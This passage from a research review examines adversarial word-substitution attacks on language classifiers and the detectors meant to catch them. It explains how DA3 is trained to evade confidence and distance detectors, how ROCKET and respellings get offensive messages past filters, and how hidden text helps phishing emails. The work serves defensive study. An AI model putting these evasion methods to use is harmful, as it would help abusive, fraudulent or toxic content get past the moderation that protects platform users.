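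Both attacks use GPT-2 to reject words that are much less likely in context than the ones they replace. In one successful antonym attack on a film review, "please" became "displease", "love" became "hate" and "young" became "old".

The constraint robustness curve plots the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack as the threshold varies. A good constraint lets through many synonym swaps before many antonym swaps, so its curve rises steeply. The summary score, ACCS, is the area under the curve divided by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates. In Morris's illustration, the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3 and the area is 0.105, so ACCS is $0.105 / (0.7 \times 0.3) = 0.5$. A perfect constraint would score 1, and one that lets through all the antonym swaps at once would score 0.

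Morris tested the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using vectors that reflect each word's context. The table gives the range of ACCS scores across three victim classifiers on each dataset. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs like the example above.

| Dataset | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.678–0.730 | 0.569–0.590 |
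| SST-2 | 0.423–0.511 | 0.290–0.407 |
| MR | 0.383–0.466 | 0.382–0.448 |

Morris concludes that the Universal Sentence Encoder is effective as a constraint and that BERTScore is "nearly ineffectual". The encoder scored higher in all nine comparisons, but the narrowest margin was 0.383 to 0.382, and Morris acknowledges that neither model scored especially high. The result is still surprising because BERTScore had matched human ratings of machine translations more closely. A model can match people's judgements on ordinary text and do poorly once an attack searches for its mistakes, and the same could be true of a detector.

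In defence of the similarity models, Morris points out that the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack at any threshold, which suggests that most adversarial examples are first-order. But the antonym attack was harder to carry out, since it had to change at least three words and many words have no antonym. Morris also counted every synonym swap as preserving the meaning, though WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word and the attack can pick one for the wrong sense.

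The experiments with detectors provide a better reply, because they suggest that finding a detector's mistakes is harder than the one-in-ten calculation implies. In that calculation, each new version of a review has an independent chance of passing. In practice, the versions share most of their words, so a detector that rejects one will often reject the rest. When Raina and Gales repeated their synonym attack but discarded any word that led to detection, the share of texts that fooled the classifier fell from 70% to 19% on IMDB and from 77% to 23% on Twitter, with similar falls on two other datasets. The Shanghai group's success rates also fell sharply.

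These falls show that most attempts fail, but the argument is about the texts that still succeed. If 19% of reviews still fool both the classifier and the detector, those reviews could be well written, or the detector could have misjudged them. Both attacks also used fixed, fairly simple search procedures, so a more thorough search might find more texts of either kind.

### Detectors that do not judge the wording

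Confidence-based detection uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability that the victim classifier gives to its chosen label:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(X) = \max_y P(y \mid X)$$

The detector flags a text if the probability the classifier gives its chosen label is too low. For example, a classifier might label an original review "positive" with 97% probability and the altered version "negative" with 54%. With a cut-off of 60%, the detector flags only the altered version. It would also flag an unaltered review whose author had mixed feelings, if the classifier's probability for its label fell below 60%.

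Distance-based detection often uses the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far the classifier's vector for a text lies from the average vector of its training texts, allowing for how much those texts vary in each direction:

$$\mathrm{MD}(X) = \sqrt{(X - \mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(X - \mu)^{\top}}$$

Here $X$ is the text's vector, $\mu$ is the average, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records the variation. For example, if vectors have two entries that average (0, 0) and vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. But the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. The wording affects this distance only through the vector, which the classifier learned to compute in order to assign labels.

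Confidence detectors depend on attacks stopping as soon as the label changes. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) changed TextFooler and other attacks to stop only when the victim model gave the wrong label a high probability, 90% on most datasets. The table shows the percentage of TextFooler's examples on SST-2 that each detector caught when every detector was set to flag at most 10% of untouched texts.

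| Detector | Stops when the label changes | Continues to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 64.0 | 31.2 |
| Distance to nearest training texts | 64.0 | 20.7 |
| Word frequency (FGWS) | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Perplexity | 31.2 | 41.9 |

The confidence and distance detectors missed many more of the new texts, though the texts were no more natural. Across three attacks, grammar errors relative to the original rose slightly, from 1.117 to 1.129, and crowd workers' ratings of how well the texts kept their meaning fell from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5. The perplexity detector caught more of the TextFooler examples than before, which suggests that their wording had become odder.

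The effect was smaller on other datasets. On news items, for example, the confidence detector's catch fell only from 95.2% to 82.0%.

Yin and colleagues also built a detector that is better at catching confident mistakes. It blanks out random words and checks whether the victim's answer changes, then switches off random parts of the victim's network and checks how much its probabilities vary. This detector caught 67.1% of the ordinary TextFooler examples on SST-2 and 62.0% of the more confident ones, which counters the objection that an attacker can evade detection simply by continuing the search. But evading this detector wouldn't show that an attack looks natural, because it too relies on the victim's behaviour.

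The detector in the Shanghai papers is a separate BERT model, trained with the sentence itself as input, which limits what these results can prove about the anomaly score. The results do show that the meaning of "undetected" depends on which detector is used.

### How the DA3 attack works

*DA3* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed to evade confidence and distance detectors. The team, from the University of Illinois Chicago and Texas A&M University, is separate from the Shanghai group. They first compared BERT-Attack's output with the original texts. On SST-2 and MRPC, BERT classified most of the originals with more than 90% confidence. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, its confidence was below 60% for most of the altered texts. Altered texts also tended to lie farther from the training data, though this was clearer on SST-2 than on MRPC.

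Like BERT-Attack, DA3 finds substitutes with a model that fills in blanks. Its main innovation is to train that model beforehand, so that its suggestions tend to leave the victim confident in the wrong label and the text close to the training data. It uses a method called LoRA, which keeps the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. The training has three steps:

1. Blank out up to 30% of a sentence's tokens and let the model fill them in. The result at this stage is a set of vectors, $X_{adv}$, and not yet a sentence.
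2. Pass those vectors to the victim classifier, and record the probability of the correct label, $P_{orig}$, and of the wrong one, $P_{adv}$.
3. Compute a penalty from these values and adjust the added parameters to reduce it.

For each text, the penalty is the sum of two parts:

$$L_{MSP} = \frac{e^{P_{orig}}}{e^{P_{orig}} + e^{P_{adv}}}, \qquad L_{MD} = \log \mathrm{MD}(X_{adv})$$

The first part falls as the victim's confidence in the wrong label rises. It is 0.48 when the victim gives the wrong label 54% and the right one 46%, and 0.28 when the split is 97% to 3%. Training therefore keeps raising that confidence after the label has changed. The second part falls as the text moves closer to the training data, and the logarithm keeps it on a similar scale to the first.

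The two parts can conflict. During training on SST-2, both fell overall, but at individual steps one often rose while the other fell. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the distance part encourages the model to restore the original words. If the model restored all of them, the sentence would be unchanged and the attack would fail.

Once trained, the model ranks and replaces words in much the same way as BERT-Attack, except that it blanks out each word first. The search stops if it reaches a limit of 40% of the tokens, and it doesn't use a detector. The penalty contains no term for how odd a sentence sounds, so any fluency has to come from the model's general ability to fill in blanks and from the pull towards the original text.

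### How often DA3 evades detection

To compare attacks, Wang, Dong and colleagues introduced the non-detectable attack success rate. It is the share of texts for which an attack both fools the victim and gets past a given detector $k$:

$$\mathrm{NASR}_k = 1 - \frac{N_{fail} + |D_k|}{|X|}$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of texts, $N_{fail}$ is the number whose label the attack fails to change, and $D_k$ is the set of successful examples that the detector flags. On SST-2, BERT labels 806 of the 872 test reviews correctly. DA3 flips the labels of 622 of those, and the confidence detector flags 185 of the 622. The detector misses the other 437, which are 54.2% of the 806.

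The table gives the ordinary success rate against BERT in percent, followed by the non-detectable rate under the confidence detector. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and in RTE it is to judge whether one text follows from another. A2T is a word-substitution attack that uses gradients.

| Attack | SST-2 | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.2 → 53.5 | 97.6 → 95.6 | 98.0 → 68.7 | 96.7 → 58.4 |
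| BERT-Attack | 58.4 → 33.6 | 84.7 → 79.2 | 95.0 → 67.2 | 89.1 → 55.3 |
| A2T | 40.3 → 20.7 | 74.8 → 71.6 | 88.1 → 62.7 | 64.8 → 46.7 |
| TextBugger | 68.6 → 37.3 | 85.0 → 81.2 | 96.5 → 68.7 | 91.6 → 62.9 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.9 → 57.6 | 91.3 → 88.8 | 94.0 → 79.6 | 88.6 → 72.4 |
| DA3 | 77.2 → 54.2 | 96.6 → 93.7 | 98.5 → 72.1 | 99.2 → 74.9 |

DA3 has the highest non-detectable rate in only 6 of 16 comparisons, though it has the second highest in another 7. The comparisons cover both detectors, all four datasets and a second victim model, RoBERTa.

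On SST-2, DeepWordBug, which misspells words, has the highest rate under the confidence detector. It gets 464 reviews past both the classifier and the detector, against 437 for DA3, and the detector flags about 30% of each attack's successes. Yet when the Shanghai group used a detector trained on DeepWordBug's output as a constraint, almost none of the attack's successes on SST-2 survived. The same kind of misspelled review is among the hardest to detect by one method and among the easiest by another, so evading a detector does not make a text natural.

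Wang, Dong and colleagues set the detector thresholds in the DA3 paper at a "99% False Positive Rate" on the training data, by which they probably meant the 99th percentile, or a false positive rate of 1%. Taken literally, the phrase means that the detectors would flag 99% of ordinary training texts. That contradicts the stated aim of sparing those texts, and the results rule it out, since the distance detector flagged only 2.7% of DA3's successes on SST-2. The appendix doesn't explain the phrase, and an earlier version of the paper, *DA3* (2023), uses the same wording. If the rate was 1%, a text had to look very unusual to be flagged, which makes evasion easier. Yin and colleagues' confidence detector caught 64.0% of TextFooler's SST-2 examples at a false positive rate of 10%, while the one in the DA3 paper caught about 44%.

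In one example from CoLA, DA3 changes "The car was driven by John to Maine" to "The car was amounted by John to Maine", and BERT's answer changes from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", which is the right answer for the new sentence. Wang, Dong and colleagues don't report whether this sentence got past the detectors, but each detector flagged only about 3% of DA3's successes on CoLA. A high non-detectable rate on this dataset therefore doesn't rule out plainly ungrammatical sentences.

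DA3's examples also transfer to larger models. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested Llama 2, a chat model with seven billion parameters, on sentences prepared against BERT and averaged the results over five prompts. Llama 2's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 89.9% to 64.2%. DA3's success rate on that dataset was 29.4%, compared with 26.6% for BERT-Attack. DA3 also had the highest success rate on RTE and MRPC, but DeepWordBug did better on CoLA.

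With Llama as the victim, the confidence detector flagged about 2.5% of DA3's successes on SST-2, compared with 29.7% when BERT was the victim. Both sets of successes come from the same altered reviews. The rates probably differ because the attack stopped when BERT's prediction changed, and there was no reason to expect Llama's confidence to be low at the same point. A measure of how natural the reviews are shouldn't depend so heavily on which classifier is the victim.

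### What each part of DA3 contributes

Wang, Dong and colleagues retrained DA3, removing one part of the penalty at a time. Without the confidence part, the success rate on SST-2 rose from 77.2% to 98.3%, but the confidence detector flagged 51.9% of the successes instead of 29.7%. The non-detectable rate fell from 54.2% to 47.3%. On the other three datasets, the confidence part lowered the detection rate by less than two percentage points.

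The distance part helped less on SST-2. Removing it raised the share of successful attacks that the distance detector flagged only from 2.7% to 2.8%, and raised the non-detectable rate from 75.1% to 80.8%. It was more useful on CoLA, where it cut the detection rate from 6.8% to 3.4%.

A simpler penalty, which only trains the model to make the victim choose the wrong label, produced a non-detectable rate of 63.0% on SST-2 under the confidence detector, better than both DA3 and DeepWordBug. DA3's penalty was better on RTE and MRPC. The SST-2 result makes sense because pushing the victim firmly towards the wrong label is the same as evading a confidence detector, and an attack can do that without any attention to style.

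A t-SNE map in the paper fits this account. BERT-Attack's altered reviews lie scattered between the untouched positive and negative ones, while DA3's altered positive reviews lie closer to the untouched negative ones, and vice versa. Wang, Dong and colleagues conclude only that DA3's reviews are harder to detect, which is a narrower claim than the Shanghai group drew from its own map and one the evidence supports better.

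### What the judges of DA3 assessed

Wang, Dong and colleagues wanted DA3's examples to go unnoticed by people as well as detectors. They asked three judges to assess 50 randomly chosen pairs of original and altered texts from each of two datasets. The judges saw the texts shuffled together, rated the grammar of each from 1 to 5 and chose a label for it. They then compared each altered text with its original and rated the meaning as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

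| Measure | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, original | 4.37 | 4.86 |
| Grammar, DA3 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Correct labels, original | 74% | 76% |
| Correct labels, DA3 | 68% | 68% |
| Meaning kept, DA3 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Meaning kept, TextFooler | 0.66 | 0.84 |

DA3's grammar scores are about a quarter of a point below the originals', and DA3 keeps the meaning slightly better than TextFooler. The samples are small, though, and the difference in correct labels on SST-2 is three reviews out of 50.

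Nobody asked the judges whether they thought a computer had altered the text, so the study did not measure suspicion. A grammar rating is a poor substitute, because a sentence can be grammatical and still strange. One of DA3's altered reviews congratulates a character because she has "corrected weight", where the original had "lost weight". The judges also did not rate the grammar of texts from any other attack. The paper doesn't separate the ratings of detected and undetected examples, so we can't tell whether the texts that evade detection read better than the ones that don't.

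### Whether a stronger detector would close the gap

A defender of the constraint can accept all these examples and argue that they only show weaknesses in the detectors used. The confidence detector is crude, and the detector in the Shanghai group's conference paper stayed fixed while the attacks searched for ways past it. Researchers could instead collect the texts that get through, add them to the training data as examples of tampering, retrain the detector and repeat. In the earlier formula, each round raises $p_{att}$ for the texts that got through, which raises their scores. The clumsy sentence that scored 0.09 would fail once attacks produced many like it. Eventually, only texts that real writers produce at least as often as attacks do would pass, and a reader would have little reason to suspect those.

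The reasoning is sound but depends on several assumptions. The detector has to be able to learn the difference between attacked and untouched texts, and it needs enough examples of each new kind of attack. Someone also has to know which attacked texts evaded it, which is easy for researchers who run the attack themselves but hard for a website that receives reviews from strangers. The untouched training texts must also cover the range of real writing, or the detector will flag honest authors with an unusual style.

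Retraining also keeps the labels "original" and "altered". If a well-written altered text gets through, the next round teaches the detector to reject it, although no reader would object. The detector may then rely more and more on differences that people can't see. A very strong detector might pass only natural texts but still reject many natural ones, possibly including texts with typos that readers may forgive.

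Finally, a text that looks natural may no longer be an adversarial example. Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to label SST-2 reviews that an attack called BAE had altered. The workers thought the sentiment had changed in 13.6% of the reviews that the researchers' detector caught and 59.7% of those it missed. In one of the missed reviews, the attack had replaced "bright" with "bad", so that most new movies now had "a bad sheen". The sentence is natural enough to pass the detector, but the review is now negative, so a classifier that labels it "negative" is correct.

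## The case that attacks need not look natural

Both views so far assume that an attack should look natural, and they disagree about whether a detector can check this. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) questions that assumption, arguing that someone trying to get a text past a filter often has no reason to care how odd it looks. If they are right, a naturalness constraint excludes attacks that would work and makes the filter look safer than it is.

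### What the sender of an offensive message needs

Chen and colleagues consider someone who wants to post an offensive message on a website that filters such messages. The message has to pass the filter, and people have to understand it. Readers may notice at once that the sender has tampered with the spelling, but they still understand the insult.

One of their examples starts from a complaint about a toaster that contains a swearword. PWWS, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, changes the swearword to "bally" and "toaster" to "wassailer", which is a synonym only when "toaster" means a person who proposes toasts. Their imitation of a real attacker puts a space inside the swearword and adds "peace peace peace" at the end. Both versions look strange, but only the second is still recognisably the same complaint.

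The sender also works under conditions that most attack papers ignore. The website reveals only whether it accepted the message, not a score. Sending hundreds of trial versions is impractical, and most senders know nothing about language models. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries. They treat small changes and fluent wording as secondary goals, which the sender can give up when they conflict with the main ones.

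This ranking applies only to security research. Researchers also use adversarial examples to test how models cope with unusual input, to explain a model's decisions and to create training data, and Chen and colleagues accept that quality can matter more for those purposes. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how BERT would handle realistic text, and a naturalness requirement suits that question. It is less suited to their other claim, that undetected examples are the real danger to language models, because a misspelled insult that gets past a filter is also a danger.

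### A benchmark of security tasks

Most attack papers test on film reviews or news topics, where a wrong label does little harm. Chen and colleagues instead assembled Advbench, ten datasets covering unreliable news, fake product reviews, toxic comments, spam and sensitive information in emails. They trained a BERT classifier on each dataset and gave the attacks access only to its decisions.

They also wrote a simple attack called ROCKET, based partly on messages that real people had posted. It adds harmless words before or after the message, then makes random changes to spelling and spacing until the classifier accepts it.

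The table shows results on a dataset of offensive tweets. For the meaning scores, three people judged 100 examples per attack from this dataset and a second one of toxic comments. A score of 2 means the harmful meaning survived intact, and 0 means it was lost. The last column gives the share of successful examples that FGWS, the word-frequency detector, flagged.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Queries per text | Meaning kept (0–2) | Flagged by FGWS (%) |
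|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4 | 78 | 0.87 | 86.0 |
| PWWS | 9.9 | 107 | 0.94 | 89.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8 | 139 | 0.35 | 33.5 |
| DeepWordBug (stronger setting) | 85.4 | 22 | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| ROCKET | 72.4 | 19 | 1.98 | 30.0 |

The two attacks that change spelling succeed most often and need the fewest queries. ROCKET also keeps the meaning almost perfectly, while BERT-Attack usually destroys it. An attacker who wants to insult someone gains nothing if a message passes the filter because it is no longer insulting.

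FGWS rarely flags tweets altered by DeepWordBug, probably because it can't find a common synonym to substitute for a misspelled word. A detector trained on misspellings, like the Shanghai group's, is much harder to evade.

The comparison favours ROCKET in one respect, because TextFooler ran without the classifier's scores, which it normally relies on. BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on five of the ten datasets and ROCKET on four, though BERT-Attack used roughly 6 to 70 times as many queries. On the two spam datasets, no attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time.

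ROCKET's settings for toxic comments are also extreme. The attack adds the word "peace" 180 times after tweets that average 14 words. Readers would still understand the insult, but a simple rule against repeated words would stop the attack. Oddly, the additions made the tweets look far more fluent by the usual measure, perplexity, which fell by 98%. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the language model's training data included a lot of informal writing. A simpler explanation is that after a few repetitions, the next "peace" is very easy to predict.

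### How people get messages past filters

Evidence from real platforms supports the claim that people who evade filters care more about being understood than about looking natural. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded about two million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. They then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose earlier messages the platform's filter had masked.

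When the filter masked a message, these users often tried again by respelling or abbreviating words, rephrasing the sentence, or spreading it over several messages. One user complained in the chat that the filter kept masking a name, then described the name piece by piece. That user was clearly not trying to hide the alteration from other players.

Kaushik and Hasan chose users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked, so their study shows how persistent people evade it but doesn't measure how often evasion works. Splitting a sentence over several messages also poses a problem for the anomaly score, which rates one text at a time, because each piece might look like ordinary chat.

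On social media, people call this kind of altered language "algospeak". Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe the writer's problem as a trade-off between being understood and being detected. If $d$ is the amount of alteration, the best choice is

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \geq 0} \; U(d)\,(1 - D(d))$$

Here $U(d)$ is the share of readers who recover the meaning and $D(d)$ is the probability that the filter flags the message. The formula has no term for how natural the message looks. Suppose that with light changes, 90% of readers understand the message and the filter flags it 80% of the time, so $U(d)(1 - D(d)) = 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. With heavier changes, 60% might understand it and the filter might flag it half the time, which gives 0.30. If even heavier changes reduce both figures to 10%, the product drops to 0.09.

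To test the idea, Fillies and colleagues took 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered up to five words in each, using seven methods. They asked seven language models whether each statement contained misinformation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still recognised the misinformation in more than 80% of the statements with five respelled words. Code words worked much better, with an average of 2.7 enough for half the statements to go undetected. But after a single replacement, the model could work out the original word only about 40% of the time.

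The success of misspellings on Advbench may not carry over to newer filters, because Chen and colleagues attacked only BERT, and common respellings are much less effective against large language models. People trying to evade those models may have to rely more on code words and rephrasing. It is less clear how well readers would understand these, because Fillies and colleagues tested comprehension on language models, not people. Members of an online community may understand code words that a model does not.

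### When a suspicious reader defeats the attack

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) take the opposite position. They point out that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing emails all have to work on people after getting past a filter, so an adversarial text should keep its meaning for readers and appear to come from a human writer. In one of their examples, an attack changes a fake news story to mention "Donald Hobo". The story may now fool the classifier, but few readers would believe it. They conclude that unnatural examples are not relevant threats. Because participants in their survey recognised 60.3% of altered texts as computer-altered, they also call existing attacks impractical wherever people read the result.

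Their own examples support only the narrower conclusion that some attacks need to look natural. A phishing email does fail if its awkward wording gives it away. But hate speech that readers no longer find hateful fails because it has lost its meaning, and a respelled slur that everyone recognises keeps its meaning even though it looks unnatural.

Tonni and colleagues reply directly to Chen and colleagues and choose their cases more carefully. A fake review has to get past the website's filter, but it is useless if shoppers dismiss it as computer-generated. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then persuade its recipient, and standard security advice is to look out for errors and poor writing. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent and natural, but they would still sacrifice fluency if it conflicted with getting past the filter or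 keeping the meaning. That ranking seems wrong for phishing, because an email that reaches the inbox still fails if it doesn't convince the recipient.

### Sorting attacks by who reads the text

A framework from research on images helps to explain why these cases differ. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the model, what input the attacker may submit, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. They distinguish five possible limits on the input:

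- Indistinguishable change: the attacker starts from a given example, and no person may be able to tell the altered version from it.
- Content-preserving change: the attacker starts from a given example and may alter it visibly, as long as the content survives.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks real to a person.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement.
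- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need an altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. In many cases a subtle change would help the attacker, but a more obvious one could also succeed.

They also consider whether the human audience sides with the attacker. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture because they want to see the fight. Morris and colleagues give a similar example for text, in which readers of an illegally shared document know that the uploader has altered it and don't mind if the meaning survives. Some online communities that promote eating disorders also use altered spellings, as *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes, and their members have good reason to learn them.

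The following table applies these distinctions to text. The first and last rows are hypothetical cases added for comparison.

| Case | Does a machine screen it? | Does a person read it? | What the text has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment meant to skew an automatic count of opinions | Yes | No | Change the classifier's label |
| Offensive message | Yes | Yes | Stay understandable |
| Pirated document | Yes | Yes, willingly | Stay readable |
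| Fake review | Yes | Yes, perhaps with doubts | Be understood and believed |
| Phishing email | Yes | Yes, perhaps with doubts | Be understood and believed |
| Scam letter on paper | No | Yes, perhaps with doubts | Be believed, with no classifier to fool |

Suspicion matters in the last three rows, but only the fake review and the phishing email also have to fool a classifier. Even for those two, word substitution may not be the obvious choice, because the attacker can write a new text instead of altering a given one. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by a language model. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. A fraudster who needs a believable review can therefore generate one instead of changing words in an existing one.

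Getting a generated review past the filter can still be hard. On one Advbench dataset, BERT separated computer-generated reviews from presumably genuine ones with 99.1% accuracy before any attack. Those reviews date from 2022 or earlier, and BERT was trained on other reviews from the same collection. A filter that wasn't trained on output from the fraudster's language model might do much worse. Meng and colleagues found that language models detected fake reviews no better than people did.

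Phishing emails can also fool the filter while still convincing the reader. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes emails with irrelevant text that the recipient cannot see but that a filter may still process. The visible message can look normal, so a detector that processed the hidden text might give the email a high anomaly score even though the reader has no reason to be suspicious. Defenders can counter this by removing invisible text before the filter runs.

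### Which success rate fits which attacker

A success rate under an anomaly-score constraint is the right figure for a website that runs the same detector and blocks every text it flags. This is true even when someone sending an insult doesn't care how the message looks, because the message still has to get past the detector.

Many websites may not run such a detector, particularly if it flags too many honest users. The constrained figure can then badly understate the threat from an attacker whose readers tolerate odd text. If a filter for offensive messages were as vulnerable to DeepWordBug as the Shanghai group's SST-2 classifier, the attack would get through 783 of every 1,000 messages that the filter would otherwise correctly block, and the constrained figure would include only 28 of them. A better measure of this threat is the unconstrained success rate, excluding texts that readers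 can no longer understand. That rate would still be too high for a website that corrects spelling before filtering, since Dyrmishi and colleagues note that spelling checkers can reverse many of these changes.

Both figures also leave out the simplest attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can submit unaltered examples and hope the model gets some wrong. A spammer with hundreds of versions of an advertisement can keep sending the ones the filter misses. Attack success rates exclude these messages because the classifier was wrong about them before any words were changed.

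For fake reviews and phishing emails, the unconstrained figure is probably too high, because it includes texts that would put readers off. The constrained figure is a better estimate only if the texts that pass the detector are also the ones that people find unsuspicious, and researchers can find that out only by asking people.

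## What the fall in success rate measures

On MR, TextFooler fools BERT on 80.5% of the reviews that BERT would otherwise label correctly, but on 35.2% when the altered review must also pass the detector. BERT is the same model in both runs, and the detector only changes which of its mistakes count as successful attacks. Tighter limits on changes in meaning have the same effect. Under the limits that Morris and colleagues tried, TextFooler's success rate fell by more than 70 points.

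Wang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that BERT is robust, because it makes fewer mistakes on text that looks normal. The same drop could also appear if BERT makes many mistakes on undetected texts that the attack's search never reaches, or if the detector rejects so many texts, including ordinary ones, that any attack would succeed less often.

### The detector's error rates

In the conference paper, Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack on each dataset. The table gives the true positive rate in percent, followed by the false positive rate. SCPN, the paraphrasing attack, cannot handle reviews as long as IMDB's.

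| Attack | MR | SST-2 | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 96.2 / 1.3 | 98.5 / 3.7 | 94.4 / 1.6 | 97.6 / 9.2 |
| TextFooler | 80.2 / 3.8 | 90.6 / 18.9 | 83.6 / 2.6 | 87.6 / 11.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 72.6 / 4.0 | 86.5 / 12.8 | 87.2 / 3.2 | 86.4 / 13.0 |
| SCPN | 94.5 / 4.1 | 94.6 / 12.6 | – | 93.0 / 13.4 |

The paper summarizes these results as an average true positive rate above 88% and an average false positive rate below 10%, but the rates vary widely between detectors. The detector for BERT-Attack on MR misses more than a quarter of the altered reviews, while the detector for TextFooler on SST-2 catches nine in ten but also flags almost one in five untouched reviews.

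### Discarding flagged texts or searching on

Suppose that each attack ran exactly as before, and the researchers then threw away every successful text that the detector flagged. The success rate would fall from $S_0$ to

$$S_{discard} = S_0 \times (1 - \mathrm{TPR})$$

where TPR is the true positive rate. For TextFooler on MR, that is 80.5% × 0.198 = 15.9%. The rate in the paper is 35.2%, more than twice as high. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its figures are enough to work it out for every dataset. The table sets the rate that discarding would produce, in percent, beside the one reported under the constraint.

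| Dataset | TextFooler: discard | reported | BERT-Attack: discard | reported | DeepWordBug: discard | reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 15.9 | 35.2 | 23.2 | 13.9 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| SST-2 | 5.7 | 31.4 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| IMDB | 14.2 | 40.4 | 11.2 | 18.9 | 4.2 | 23.2 |
| MNLI | 10.7 | 38.3 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 25.2 |

On all four datasets, TextFooler succeeds much more often under the constraint than it would if its flagged outputs were simply discarded, so it must often find another version when the detector rejects one. Out of 1,000 MR reviews that BERT labels correctly, TextFooler fools BERT on 805 without the constraint. The detector would flag about 646 of those, leaving 159. Under the constraint, the attack succeeds on 352, so it finds an undetected alternative for about 193 of the 646, or 30%. The same calculation gives 46% on SST-2 and 36% on both IMDB and MNLI.

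This matters for the claim that BERT fails mostly on unnatural text. The detector checks only the first successful version of a review that TextFooler produces. For roughly a third of the reviews whose first version is flagged, BERT also fails on another version that the detector accepts.

BERT-Attack shows a different pattern, falling well short of the discard figure on MR, matching it on SST-2 and modestly exceeding it on IMDB and MNLI. The difference may come from the design of the two attacks. TextFooler tests all the substitutes for a word before choosing among those that flip the label, so if the detector rejects its choice, others may remain, whereas BERT-Attack returns the first substitute that flips the label. Li and colleagues also limit BERT-Attack to a set share of the most important words, so it can run out of words to change while TextFooler still has words left to try.

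That would explain a small gain over discarding, but not a loss. If the detector checked a text only after its label had flipped, every success it would have passed would still count, so the rate could not fall below the discard figure. The rate can fall if the detector also checks the intermediate versions. An attack that needs two swaps might produce a flagged text after the first and an acceptable one after the second. A check at every step blocks the first swap, so the attack never reaches the second. TextFooler applies its sentence-similarity test to every candidate in this way. Neither of the Shanghai papers specifies where in the search the detector acts, but the code released with the conference paper should show this.

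The comparison also takes detection rates and success rates from separate experiments, which may have used different samples of text and possibly different versions of the detector. This is unlikely to change the conclusion for TextFooler, because discarding alone would produce the reported success rate on SST-2 only if the detector caught 48.5% of the altered reviews instead of 90.6%. A smaller error could explain BERT-Attack's shortfall on MR, which would disappear if the detector caught 83.6% of the altered reviews instead of 72.6%.

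The journal paper allows a second calculation, using the general detector that Wang and colleagues trained on all four attacks. TextFooler again does far better than discarding, with 39.8% against 14.6% on MR and 35.9% against 6.3% on SST-2. BERT-Attack again does worse than discarding on MR (15.4% against 20.9%), and this time on SST-2 too (11.7% against 14.3%). BERT-Attack's shortfall is therefore probably not specific to one detector, though both papers may have used the same attacked texts.

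### How much depends on the search

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, measured how much an attack's success depends on its search when everything else stays the same. They fixed the source of substitutes and the limits on the text, then ran different search methods on 500 MR reviews. The methods included:

- TextFooler's ranking of words by importance.
- Beam search, which tries changes to every word and keeps the eight best versions at each step.
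- Particle swarm optimisation, which keeps 60 versions at once and mixes each with the best ones found so far.

The table gives the success rate against BERT in percent, with the average number of queries per review in brackets. HowNet, like WordNet, is a hand-built resource on word meanings. These experiments used no detector.

| Source of substitutes | TextFooler's ranking | Beam search | Particle swarm |
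|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 17.0 (29) | 21.8 (175) | 21.8 (2,413) |
| HowNet | 53.6 (59) | 81.2 (632) | 82.4 (2,039) |
| WordNet | 54.0 (40) | 65.8 (303) | 65.4 (2,078) |

With HowNet, TextFooler's ranking fails on about a third of the reviews on which particle swarm succeeds. A tester who relied on the ranking would overestimate BERT's robustness. The two stronger methods search in different ways, but their success rates are within about a point of each other, which suggests that they succeed on most of the reviews where an attack is possible. The remaining failures probably reflect the classifier and the limits on the text.

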